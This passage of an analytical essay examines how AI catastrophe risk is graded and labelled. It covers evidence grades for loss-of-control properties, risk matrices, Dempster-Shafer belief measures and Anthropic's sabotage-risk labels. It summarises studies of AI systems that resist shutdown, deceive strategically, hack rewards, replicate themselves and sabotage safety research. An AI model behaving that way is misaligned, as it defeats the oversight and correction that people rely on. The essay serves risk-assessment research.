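Uuk and colleagues grade the evidence for a danger without assessing how bad it would be or what anyone should do about it. They study one route to catastrophe, in which an AI system seeks power and resists human control. They drew eight properties that such a system would need from earlier descriptions of this route, then examined 19 studies of whether AI systems have them. They searched for studies until August 2025 and favoured influential ones explicitly connected to loss of control.

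They scored each study on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures the property at all. A model may recognise a test question because it has memorised it, not because it understands that someone is testing it. Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property. A test of copying files covers only part of an AI system's ability to spread by itself. External validity is whether the result would carry over to ordinary use, which is doubtful if researchers tested one model in a single artificial situation.

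Three authors independently scored each kind of validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided. They had used AI models to look for flaws in the studies, but not to assign scores. Uuk and colleagues then converted the three scores into a grade for each study.

| Scores for validity | If the study found the property | If the study found evidence against it |
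|---|---|---|
| At least two "reasonable", none "insufficient" | Highly plausible | Highly implausible |
| Mostly "proceed with caution", none "insufficient" | Weakly plausible | Weakly implausible |
| Any "insufficient" | Speculative | Speculative |

Finally, they combined the grades of all the studies of a property. A property is highly plausible if at least one study supports that grade and no study suggests, even weakly, that the property is implausible. It is weakly plausible if that is the highest grade any study supports and most of the evidence points toward plausibility. The same rules apply in reverse to the implausible grades. A property is speculative if every study of it is speculative, or if studies of similar quality contradict each other in roughly equal numbers.

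Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 grades in all. Uuk and colleagues also worked out how the results would change with stricter or more generous scorers.

| Property | What the AI system does | Grades of the studies | Overall grade | Strict to generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Plans and acts by itself | 2 weakly plausible, 1 speculative | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
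| Autonomous replication | Makes copies of itself and keeps them running | 1 weakly plausible, 1 weakly implausible | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization | Pursues a goal that worked in training but causes trouble later | 1 weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changes people's minds | 2 weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
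| Reward hacking | Exploits mistakes in how its developers reward it | 2 weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resists being shut down | 2 weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knows what it is and uses that knowledge | 2 weakly plausible, 1 speculative, 2 weakly implausible, 1 highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
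| Strategic deception | Gives people false beliefs to get what it wants | 4 weakly plausible, 2 speculative, 1 weakly implausible | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports calling loss of control "weakly plausible". No study scored "reasonable" for external validity. They suggest that studies of the most dangerous abilities may be unable to reach that score responsibly, because a fully realistic test of whether an AI system can escape would have to give it a real chance of escaping. A study can still earn the top grade with "reasonable" scores for the other two kinds of validity, as the study that found situational awareness highly implausible did.

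The grades may already be out of date, because the studies tested systems available up to mid-2025 and the paper appeared more than a year later. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that newer systems may differ and that the evidence for several properties was growing stronger. Their grade for situational awareness therefore doesn't show that today's systems lack it. Anyone who quotes one of these grades should also give the cut-off date.

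The grades also separate the properties less than the number of categories suggests. About 79 per cent of the individual scores were "proceed with caution", and 20 of the 25 study grades were weakly plausible or weakly implausible. Six of the eight properties tie at weakly plausible. Strict scoring would keep strategic deception at that grade and move the other five to speculative.

### What "speculative" and "weakly plausible" hide

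A property can be graded "speculative" because studies conflict or because the only study is very weak. For autonomous replication, one study reported that AI systems could copy themselves without human help, and another found that models fell short on the tasks this would require. Both studies had the same validity scores, so they cancelled out and the property was graded speculative. Researchers should find out why two fairly good studies disagree in a case like this, but run a better study when the only one is very weak.

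New research can also lower a grade without anyone finding a flaw in the old research. Uuk and colleagues' rules would grade replication as weakly plausible if only the positive study existed. Goal misgeneralization has that grade based on a single study, so it ranks above replication, which researchers have examined twice. This makes sense if the grade measures how clearly the evidence points one way, but a reader could easily think it measures the amount of evidence.

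Uuk and colleagues partly acknowledge the problem. They note that a positive study in an artificial setting gets the same "speculative" label as a study that found no evidence, and they ask readers to check the direction of the evidence as well. Printing the reason beside the grade would be safer, for example "speculative: two fair studies, one for and one against". Belief and Plausibility, the two measures from the example of the half-seen die, also distinguish conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence.

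"Weakly plausible" is also misleading because it sounds like "not very likely". Uuk and colleagues reject this meaning in their abstract and explain that the phrase refers to supporting evidence with serious limitations, but people who see only the table of results won't read that explanation. Even specialists could be confused, since one definition they cite from risk analysis treats plausibility as a combination of likelihood and the strength of the supporting knowledge. "Low-quality evidence for" would be clumsier but much harder to misunderstand.

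The overall verdict is also weak because it rests on the strongest of the eight grades. Uuk and colleagues call loss of control weakly plausible because no property received a stronger grade. They don't combine the grades, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties work together. Yet they describe the properties as necessary for loss of control, and the evidence for a series of necessary steps is usually only as good as the evidence for the weakest one. By that standard, the verdict would be "speculative" or worse. A defender could reply that not all eight properties are necessary, since an AI system might gain power without copying itself. The verdict is best read as a summary of research on the individual properties.

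### Four rules, four orders

The institute can apply the same method to its own list, using Chin's historical parallels. For A, the parallel is Stuxnet, which wrecked real machines, so construct validity is reasonable. The attack hit one plant rather than several countries' grids and didn't involve AI, so the other two scores are "proceed with caution". Together, these scores make A weakly plausible.

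The other three scenarios are speculative. The 2001 anthrax attack is insufficient evidence for B because anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. The institute could improve this grade by adding studies of how much AI helps people make biological weapons. Uuk and colleagues leave out gradual handovers like C, for which the institute has only the analogy of the Flash Crash. D depends on an AI system copying itself, and the evidence on that conflicts.

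| Rule | Order, highest first |
|---|---|
| Severity, counting deaths | B, A, D, C |
| Irreversibility | C and D tied, B, A |
| Response required | D, B, A and C tied |
| Quality of evidence | A, then B, C and D tied |

Every scenario comes first under at least one ranking rule, alone or in a tie. An author who wants to draw attention to a particular danger can therefore find a respectable rule that puts it on top. To prevent this, the institute should choose its rule before it sees the results. It should also name the rule in the heading, using "Scenarios in order of irreversibility", for example, instead of the much less clear "Top risks".

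The choice of ranking rule depends on how readers will use the list. A hospital planner preparing for casualties needs a ranking by severity. A research funder may want to read the evidence ranking from the bottom up, because the scenarios with the weakest evidence most need study. The evidence ranking is a biased guide to danger because it favours scenarios that resemble past events. Uuk and colleagues warn that the evidence for loss of control may look less mature than the evidence for simpler risks, even when the danger is comparable.

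If one scenario ranks at least as high as another under all four rules and higher under at least one, the institute can put it ahead without any arithmetic. D ranks above C for severity and response and ties with it on the other two, so the institute can put D ahead of C. The rules conflict for the other five pairs. For example, B ranks above A under three rules but below it on evidence. Anyone who wants a complete order has to decide which rule matters more.

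### Why ordinal scores must not be multiplied

Suppose the institute scores each scenario from 1 to 3 for severity and from 1 to 3 for irreversibility, and multiplies the scores. A scenario with scores of 3 and 1 gets 3, and one with scores of 2 and 2 gets 4, so the second ranks higher. Now suppose the institute labels the top level 10 instead of 3. Its judgments are the same, because the top level is still above the middle one, but the products are now 10 and 4, so the first scenario ranks higher.

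These scores are ordinal, meaning they show the order of the levels but not the distances between them. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, compares them to school grades and the ranks in a race. A runner who finishes third did not necessarily take three times as long as the winner. Krisper notes that people multiply the numbers that stand for "high" and "moderate", though nobody would try to multiply the words themselves.

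The same five levels are numbered in several ways, including 1 to 5, 0 to 4, and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Multiplying scores from 0 to 4 gives even the most severe catastrophe a total of zero if it scores 0 on the other scale. In failure mode and effects analysis, a common method for finding weaknesses in products, engineers multiply a severity score from 1 to 10 by other scores to get a "risk priority number". A fault that is easy to detect gets a lower number, although, as Krisper objects, detecting a hazard doesn't make it less severe.

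Adding or averaging ordinal scores causes the same problem, which also affects the World Economic Forum's ranking. If two experts both give one risk a 4, but give another risk a 1 and a 6, the averages are 4 and 3.5. Had the survey labelled its top two levels 9 and 10 instead of 6 and 7, the second average would be 5 and the order would reverse. With a thousand experts, many of the gaps between risks may be large enough to survive relabelling, but you can't tell which from the averages alone. Publishing the share of experts who chose each level would be safer, because relabelling doesn't change those shares.

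Adding scores does make sense if each step on a scale multiplies a real quantity by roughly the same amount. If one more point means ten times as many deaths on one scale and ten times the probability on another, adding the two scores amounts to multiplying deaths by probability. Carmakers add roughly logarithmic scores like these for severity, exposure to a hazard and the driver's ability to control it. But an author can only build such a likelihood scale if she knows each probability to within a factor of ten or so, in which case she could publish those ranges.

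### Cox's case against risk matrices

Organisations often combine ordinal scores in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell's colour shows how much priority a risk should get. This avoids explicit multiplication, but whoever colours the cells still has to decide how to weigh likelihood against severity.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed these grids mathematically and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction, for instance less than 10 per cent, of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks often fall in the same cell. Two people can also give the same risk opposite ratings, because choosing a category for an uncertain harm requires judgement.

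A matrix can also rank the smaller risk higher. Krisper repeats an example from Cox's work in which one machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both leaks would arguably get the highest rating for frequency. The ounce leak would be rated negligible in severity and get a medium priority overall, while the ten-pound leak would get a high priority. Yet the first machine leaks 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

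Cox shows that when more severe hazards are less likely, a matrix can be "worse than useless", because its users would make better decisions by choosing at random. In a simple example, each hazard's probability in per cent and its severity as a percentage of the worst possible loss always add up to 75. The matrix divides each scale at 50 and rates a hazard "low" if both figures are below 50 and "medium" if only one is.

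A hazard with a probability of 40 and a severity of 35 is rated low, and its expected loss is 0.40 × 35 = 14. A hazard with a probability of 10 and a severity of 65 is rated medium, but its expected loss is 0.10 × 65 = 6.5. In both cases, probability and severity add up to 75. When two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is larger the closer together they are, and the figures for a low-rated hazard are always closer together than those for a medium-rated one. The matrix therefore ranks every such pair of low and medium hazards in the wrong order, which is worse than ranking them by coin toss, since that would get about half of them right.

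The blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that many situations involve a mixture of likely, mild risks and unlikely, severe ones. The institute's report has this mixture, with fraud as the likely, mild risk and the four catastrophes as the unlikely, severe ones.

Cox judges matrices by expected loss, which isn't the only reasonable standard. Someone who cares especially about irreversible harm may want a rare catastrophe to rank above a common accident with a larger expected loss. She should then rank the risks by irreversibility and say so, rather than use a matrix, which hides that preference in the colours of its cells.

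Krisper concludes that people should replace matrices with fully quantitative methods, which use ranges and probability distributions instead of scores. That is good advice for fuel leaks, and perhaps for the early steps of scenario A, but for D it would require probabilities that the institute can't defend. Cox is more cautious and recommends using matrices carefully and explaining the judgements behind them. A matrix would add nothing for the institute's four scenarios, because all four belong in the same "remote" row and would differ only in severity. It would make a difference only if the institute put fraud and accidents on the same grid, and in that case the rankings would be least reliable.

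## Can uncertainty be measured by something other than probability?

An evidence grade describes the research on a danger in a word or two. In May 2026 Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed describing the evidence with numbers that are not probabilities. He takes them from Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statistician Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed in a 1976 book. Lohn's example is a die with three of its six faces visible, one of which is a star. The Belief that a roll will show a star is 1/6, because one face is known to be a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden faces could also be stars. The natural estimate of the probability is 1/3, the share of visible faces that are stars.

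### Three numbers instead of one

Lohn describes what an expert knows about a catastrophe with a triplet, [C, N, I]. C is the expert's certainty that the catastrophe will happen, N is her certainty that it won't, and I is her ignorance. The three numbers add up to 1. Belief in the catastrophe is C, and its Plausibility is 1 − N, or C + I. For a star on the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], since one face shows a star, two are blank and three are hidden.

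C and N can add up to less than 1 because weak evidence for something isn't evidence against it. In Lohn's courtroom example, Mrs Peacock, a witness who is 80 per cent reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The jury has a Belief of 0.8 in his guilt. The other 0.2 doesn't count towards his innocence, since an unreliable witness can be right by accident. The triplet is therefore [0.8, 0, 0.2].

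Lohn turns a triplet into a probability by leaving out the ignorance and calculating C/(C + N), the share of the evidence that favours the catastrophe. This gives the correct value of 1/3 for the die. But two very different triplets both give 0.25, which was the concerned group's starting estimate in the 2023 study.

An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know everything relevant. She sees the future as a roll of a four-sided die with one bad face, so her Belief, Plausibility and probability are all 0.25. An expert with the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has hardly any evidence, so her Belief is 0.001 and her Plausibility is 0.997. A policymaker who hears "25 per cent" from the first expert can decide now how much to spend on protection, because that expert thinks there is nothing left to find out. If he hears it from the second, he may want to fund research first, because almost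 any discovery could change the figure.

Lohn also shows that the two sides in the 2023 study could have had the same Belief. The sceptics' 0.001 could come from [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's 0.25 from [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Lohn doubts this happened, because each side had its own arguments, but nobody asked the participants the questions that would settle it.

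### From a triplet back to a probability

Philippe Smets used a standard alternative to Lohn's conversion in his version of the theory. It splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, giving C + I/2.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | C/(C + N) | C + I/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] (the die) | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
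| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 | 0.499 |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |
| [0, 0, 1] (total ignorance) | 0 | 1 | Undefined | 0.5 |

The two methods agree when there is no ignorance, but a triplet is unnecessary in that case. For the expert who knows almost nothing, one method gives 0.25 and the other 0.499. In Lohn's example of two groups with the same Belief, his method gives probabilities that differ by a factor of 250, while the other method gives 0.25 and 0.5.

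Lohn remarks in a footnote that ignorance is in effect a prior probability of 0.5. But someone who starts at 0.5 and then gains only the slight evidence in [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] should stay very close to 0.5. His formula magnifies tiny differences. If the expert swapped her first two numbers, her probability would jump from 0.25 to 0.75, even though hardly anyone can tell a certainty of 0.001 from one of 0.003. An expert with a trace of evidence for a catastrophe and none against would get a probability of 1.

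Splitting the ignorance equally among the outcomes also makes the probability of catastrophe depend on how the outcomes are listed. With total ignorance and two outcomes, catastrophe gets 50 per cent. If the fictional institute lists its four scenarios and "no catastrophe" as five outcomes, catastrophe gets 80 per cent, although nobody has learned anything. To turn a triplet into a probability, someone also has to decide what to believe before seeing any evidence, and people who argue about AI catastrophe disagree about that.

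### Combining two experts

Suppose two experts have the triplets [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Neither admits any ignorance. To combine the triplets, Lohn first multiplies each of the first expert's numbers by each of the second's.

| | Second expert: catastrophe, 0.2 | Second expert: none, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First expert: catastrophe, 0.15 | 0.03 (they agree) | 0.12 (they conflict) |
| First expert: none, 0.85 | 0.17 (they conflict) | 0.68 (they agree) |

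The conflict is 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29. Under Yager's rule, the analyst counts all of it as ignorance and gets [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Belief is 0.03, and Plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32, which is higher than either expert's figure. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the conflict and divides the remaining values by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 so that they add up to 1 again. The result is [0.042, 0.958, 0], so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.042.

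Discarding the conflict makes sense if contradictory cases are impossible. In Lohn's courtroom, a second witness, Miss Scarlett, is 75 per cent reliable and accuses Professor Plum. If only one person committed the murder, the witnesses can't both be reliable, so the jury can rule out that case, which had a weight of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The case where only Mrs Peacock is reliable has a weight of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 out of the remaining 0.4, so Belief in Mustard's guilt is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. An analyst who chooses Yager's rule instead treats the contradiction as a sign that something is wrong with the evidence, without claiming to know what.

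Combining the views of two experts who are 15 and 20 per cent certain of catastrophe gives 4.2 per cent, which is lower than either. Lohn explains that each expert independently provides evidence against catastrophe, and that ordinary Bayesian updating gives the same answer. This holds if both started from 50 per cent and moved down. If both had started from 1 per cent and moved up, each would have found evidence for catastrophe, and combining their evidence by Bayes' rule would give about 81 per cent. An analyst who has only the two triplets can't tell where the experts started.

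Both rules also require the experts to be independent, and people who study AI risk mostly read the same papers. If ten experts each have the triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85], either rule gives a combined Belief of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.80. But if they all got their 0.15 from the same article, the combined Belief should still be 0.15. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which resembles averaging. For two experts with equal weights, the analyst multiplies their numbers for each outcome, takes the square root, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

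Lohn shows how much this matters using an example of two experts whose statements an analyst considers only 30 per cent reliable. The analyst multiplies the experts' certainties by 0.3 and assigns the remaining 0.7 to ignorance, which gives [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

| Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Yager's rule | 0.076 | 0.59 |
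| Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

Dempster's and Yager's rules give nearly the same result here because the experts claim to know so little that they hardly conflict. Whether the experts are independent matters more than which rule the analyst uses.

### Zadeh's doctors

Lohn concedes that combining evidence can have paradoxical results, and cites Zadeh's *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). Lotfi Zadeh, who founded fuzzy logic, devised the best-known case. In the version given in *Zadeh Example*, two doctors examine the same patient. One gives meningitis a probability of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01, while the other gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and multiplying their probabilities for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the conflicting combinations and divides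 0.0001 by the total that remains, which is also 0.0001. The analyst therefore concludes that the patient certainly has a tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely.

*General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) describes a generalised version in which the result doesn't depend on the doctors' numbers, so the tumour would be just as certain if each doctor had given it a one-in-a-million chance.

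Not everyone thinks this discredits the rule. *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (2013) states that Shafer convincingly answered Zadeh in 1984. The result is defensible if both doctors are perfectly reliable and the list of diseases is complete, because each has ruled out the other's main diagnosis and only the tumour is left. But doctors make mistakes, and if the analyst treats each as 90 per cent reliable, Dempster's rule gives a Belief of about 0.47 each for meningitis and concussion and 0.01 for the tumour. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that discounting sources in this way does not solve every problem, and that no theory lets an analyst know beforehand when to trust the rule.

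The fictional institute would face the same paradox if it asked which catastrophe is likely to come first. One expert might be 99 per cent sure of scenario A (the attack on power grids) and another 99 per cent sure of scenario B (the pandemic), while both give 1 per cent to scenario D (the escape). Dempster's rule would then make D certain. Even with a single catastrophe, one overconfident expert can overrule everyone else. If she says she is sure that nothing will happen, [0, 1, 0], and a colleague has the triplet [0.999, 0, 0.001], the combined result is still [0, 1, 0]. Aragão and Alcântara (2024) describe the general fault in *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST Benchmark Problem*, where they note that the rule can disregard people who are as expert and credible as the rest.

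Yager's rule avoids the doctors' paradox. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* tests a milder version, with 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 0.99 and 0.01. It shows that Dempster's rule still treats as certain a diagnosis that both doctors gave only 0.1, while Yager's rule gives that diagnosis 0.01 and assigns the other 0.99 to ignorance. But the result of Yager's rule can depend on the order in which the experts' opinions are combined. Suppose one expert is certain of catastrophe and two are certain there will be none. If an analyst first combines two experts who disagree, the result is total ignorance, and adding the third then makes "no catastrophe" certain. If the analyst first combines the two who agree, adding the third produces total ignorance.

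### Pearl's objections

Lohn also quotes Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on probabilistic reasoning, as agreeing that Belief and Plausibility "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". Pearl did write this in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), but in the next sentence he argues that the methods for combining evidence into a basis for decisions can't use that richness.

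Pearl interprets Belief as the probability that the evidence proves a claim, which can be much lower than the probability that the claim is true. An engineer deciding whether to replace a component usually needs to know the chance that it is faulty rather than the chance that she can prove it is.

He illustrates the difference with a story about a sandwich. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter tosses a coin and guesses ham if it lands heads and turkey if it lands tails. Paul has a 50 per cent chance of winning with either filling, so he has no reason to find out which it is. But his Belief that he will win is zero, because neither heads nor tails proves that Peter has guessed correctly when the filling is unknown. If Mary tells Paul the filling, his Belief rises to 0.5 whichever it is, because one side of the coin would now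 prove a win. Someone who acted on Belief would therefore pay for information that makes no difference to his chances. A government that acted on it could waste money on research in the same way.

Another of Pearl's examples casts doubt on the measure of ignorance. One of three prisoners is guilty, and each is equally likely to be. The first asks a jailer to name one of the other two who is innocent, and the jailer names the second. If the first prisoner is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how he chooses. Depending on his habits, the probability that the first prisoner is guilty is now anywhere from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule nevertheless gives a Belief and a Plausibility of exactly 1/2, leaving no ignorance, although the jailer's habits are still unknown. Pearl concludes that the gap between Plausibility and Belief doesn't measure how much we don't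 know. In Lohn's triplet that gap is I, so a small I after several rounds of combining doesn't prove that the experts know much.

He also found that the theory gives poor results for conditional statements. Suppose the evidence supports a conclusion to degree 0.9 if some assumption is true and 0.7 if it is false. Intuitively, the overall support should be between 0.7 and 0.9, but the usual way of encoding such statements gives 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. An author who describes one set of risks for slow AI progress and another for fast progress would run into this problem.

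One reply to Pearl's paper, *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions*, accepts his argument under its stated assumptions, but calls it somewhat weaker if a theory's numbers don't need a meaning independent of how people use them. In the sandwich and prisoners examples, that doesn't much help a policymaker, who has to act on the numbers. Pearl did see a role for the theory in recording what people mean when they report evidence. Someone who says "I think so, but I'm only 20 per cent sure" usually wants her listener to become more confident. Pearl would translate her statement into a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25, which raises a listener's odds from 1 to 999 to 1.25 to 999. The listener becomes more confident without being committed to anything like 20 per cent.

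### When nobody knows anything

With no evidence either way, the triplet is [0, 0, 1], and catastrophe and no catastrophe both have a Plausibility of 1. Any story too vague to refute also has a Plausibility of 1, and so does the planet-cooling AI unless someone has evidence against it.

A scenario can be fully Plausible in Lohn's sense just because nobody has looked into it, even if nobody can explain how it would happen. It can also become less Plausible when researchers find some evidence against it, even if they find much stronger evidence for it. If [0, 0, 1] becomes [0.6, 0.2, 0.2], Belief rises from 0 to 0.6 but Plausibility falls from 1 to 0.8, so quoting Plausibility alone would make the danger seem to have shrunk.

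Lohn expects that high ignorance may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and motivate more aggressive policy. Such numbers would be a poor reason to act, since every catastrophe that nobody has studied would get an equally large one. A sceptic could avoid this result by counting general doubts as evidence against the catastrophe, such as the fact that most predicted disasters never happen. But N would then depend on how much weight she gives those doubts, so she would still have to defend her starting point.

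The inputs are also still somebody's opinion. Lohn concedes that Belief and Plausibility, like probability, are "attempts to quantify the unknowable", and that policymakers should be just as sceptical of them. He thinks they could be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have more practice with probabilities, or more accurate, if it is easier to judge an expert's reliability than the truth of what she says. That might be true of a witness who has testified in many trials, but an AI expert has no record on catastrophes, so an analyst who calls her 30 per cent reliable is making up that figure too. Lohn says accuracy isn't the main reason to use these measures, which are meant to help people think and talk about risk.

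### Possibility theory and probability intervals

Zadeh proposed another alternative, possibility theory, in 1978. Every event has a possibility between 0 and 1, and at least one outcome must have a possibility of 1. The institute might give 1 to "no catastrophe", 0.4 to scenario A and 0.2 to scenario D. The necessity of an event is 1 minus the possibility that it doesn't happen, so every catastrophe on this list has a necessity of 0, because "no catastrophe" has a possibility of 1. A lower possibility roughly means that the event would be more surprising, and an author can often rank the scenarios without using the exact numbers.

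The possibility that at least one of several events happens is the highest of their individual possibilities. For A and D, it is 0.4. The institute therefore doesn't need to know whether the scenarios are correlated. Not knowing this made the percentages in the 2026 Delphi study so hard to combine. The drawback is that if forty scenarios each have a possibility of 0.4, the possibility that at least one happens is still 0.4, although a government facing forty separate ways to lose control should worry more than a government facing one.

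Probability intervals give each event a lower and an upper probability. For the die, the interval for a star runs from 1/6 to 4/6, the same as Belief and Plausibility. But if an analyst knows only that none of three rival outcomes has a probability above 1/2, he can express that with intervals, while Pearl shows that no assignment of Belief and Plausibility can express it. In the case of the three prisoners, the interval remains "between 0 and 1/2", which doesn't overstate what is known. Pearl objects that intervals tend to be too wide to be informative after an update, though they do show where knowledge is missing.

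A probability interval for a remote AI scenario needs a defensible upper limit, which the evidence seldom provides. An author who can defend one should probably publish the interval, because readers already know what a probability is and don't have to learn a second meaning of "plausible".

### The two questions without the arithmetic

Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An author can answer the two evidence questions in words, without Lohn's mathematics of triplets, conversions and combination rules.

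For scenario D, the institute could cite the two conflicting studies of whether AI systems can copy themselves, and admit that nobody knows what a far more capable system would try to do. For scenario A, it could cite Stuxnet as evidence for the scenario, and the extra people and money needed to attack several countries' grids at once as evidence against it. For the planet-cooling AI, it would have no evidence to cite either way. Readers could then see that the three cases differ, even though D and the planet-cooling AI might both have a Plausibility close to 1.

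The answers still require judgement about what counts as evidence. If testers have looked hard for a dangerous ability and not found it, that is evidence that today's systems lack it. If nobody has looked, the institute should leave the space blank. General doubts should go on a separate line. A sceptic might think escape unlikely because great changes usually come slowly. That is a reason, but it applies equally to every scenario on the list, so readers should be able to tell it apart from a test in which an AI system tried to copy itself and failed.

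## What does a label such as "very low" tell a reader?

An author who describes evidence in words will probably want to add a short verdict, since many readers look at nothing else. Anthropic has published such verdicts on its own models since October 2025. In August 2026 it changed its verdict from "very low" to "low", and readers have to work out what the two labels meant to interpret the change.

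### A year of labels

The verdicts concern the risk that an AI model, without anyone telling it to, does something that makes a later catastrophe more likely, such as tampering with research meant to keep future models safe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called this risk "very low, but not completely negligible" for the model Claude Opus 4. They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected.

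In February 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same label, "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, repeats that label and adds one for each of three other dangers. In April Anthropic changed the label to "very low, but higher than for previous models" for Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that worked with less supervision. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) calls Mythos Preview the company's best-aligned model so far, but also discloses errors in training, monitoring and security.

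Later labels came with similar comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 puts the risk at very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". The label for Claude Opus 5 was "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*. On 14 August, Anthropic published a new risk report covering events up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The label was now "low", and Anthropic kept that label in September for Claude Opus 5.5.

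| Date | Model | Label |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 | Very low |
| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
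| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | Mainly Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |

The comparisons are useful. Readers of the April label learned that the risk had gone up, which they couldn't have learned from "very low" alone. But they couldn't tell whether it had gone up by 10% or tenfold, or how much further it could rise before Anthropic would have to stop calling it "very low".

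The word "very" is also easy to leave out. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported the February label as "low, but not negligible". Anthropic's own February risk report labels three of the four dangers "very low" but, in summing up, calls all four "low". The system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had "low" in its summary and "very low" in a later section until Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June. Such slips matter because somebody who knew only Axios' February wording and the August label would have thought that nothing had changed.

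### Is there a scale?

Anthropic doesn't define "very low" or "low" where a reader would look for a definition. The summary tables in the February and April documents use these labels without a key. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk, requires a risk report to assess each danger and the overall risk, but its instructions for those reports don't list levels to choose from. On its page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) says the reports "quantify risk", but the summary tables describe it with adjectives.

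The closest thing to a definition of "very low" is in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which explains that Anthropic considers the risk very low but not negligible in the sense that the models "do not pose a significant risk". "Significant" is also vague. Bowman and colleagues stressed that they were describing the existing risk and not claiming to have reached any level set in advance.

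They also used the words loosely. They called the overall risk of sabotage "very low", but wrote that several ways it could happen had "similar but low levels of absolute risk". If "low" were a tier above "very low", these statements would contradict each other, because the overall risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. They presumably meant "low" in its everyday sense. That is reasonable, but it means readers shouldn't treat the 2025 label as a position on a scale.

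The same policy precisely defines the point at which AI has automated AI research. This happens if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI is a plausible cause of a doubling in the rate of progress. People can disagree about whether a model has reached that point while using the same definition.

A tier can also get its meaning from what happens when a risk falls into it. American accountants know that a company usually doesn't have to disclose a remote loss, even though they have no number for "remote". Anthropic's policy attaches a duty to "high". If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and defends carrying on partly because its competitors pose similar risks, it has to publish an analysis of those competitors. The rules for risk reports attach no such duty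 to the step from "very low" to "low". The policy's recommendations aim to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low", and both labels seem to meet that aim.

The February report gives two examples that tie its labels to conditions an outsider could partly check. If AI models couldn't reliably do complex technical work, and people closely reviewed everything they did, Anthropic would consider harmful sabotage "very unlikely". If models routinely did the work of senior engineers with very little oversight, it would consider such harm "highly plausible". In April, Anthropic kept the second example but replaced "highly plausible" with "higher", which removed the upper end of the scale.

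### A very low risk of what?

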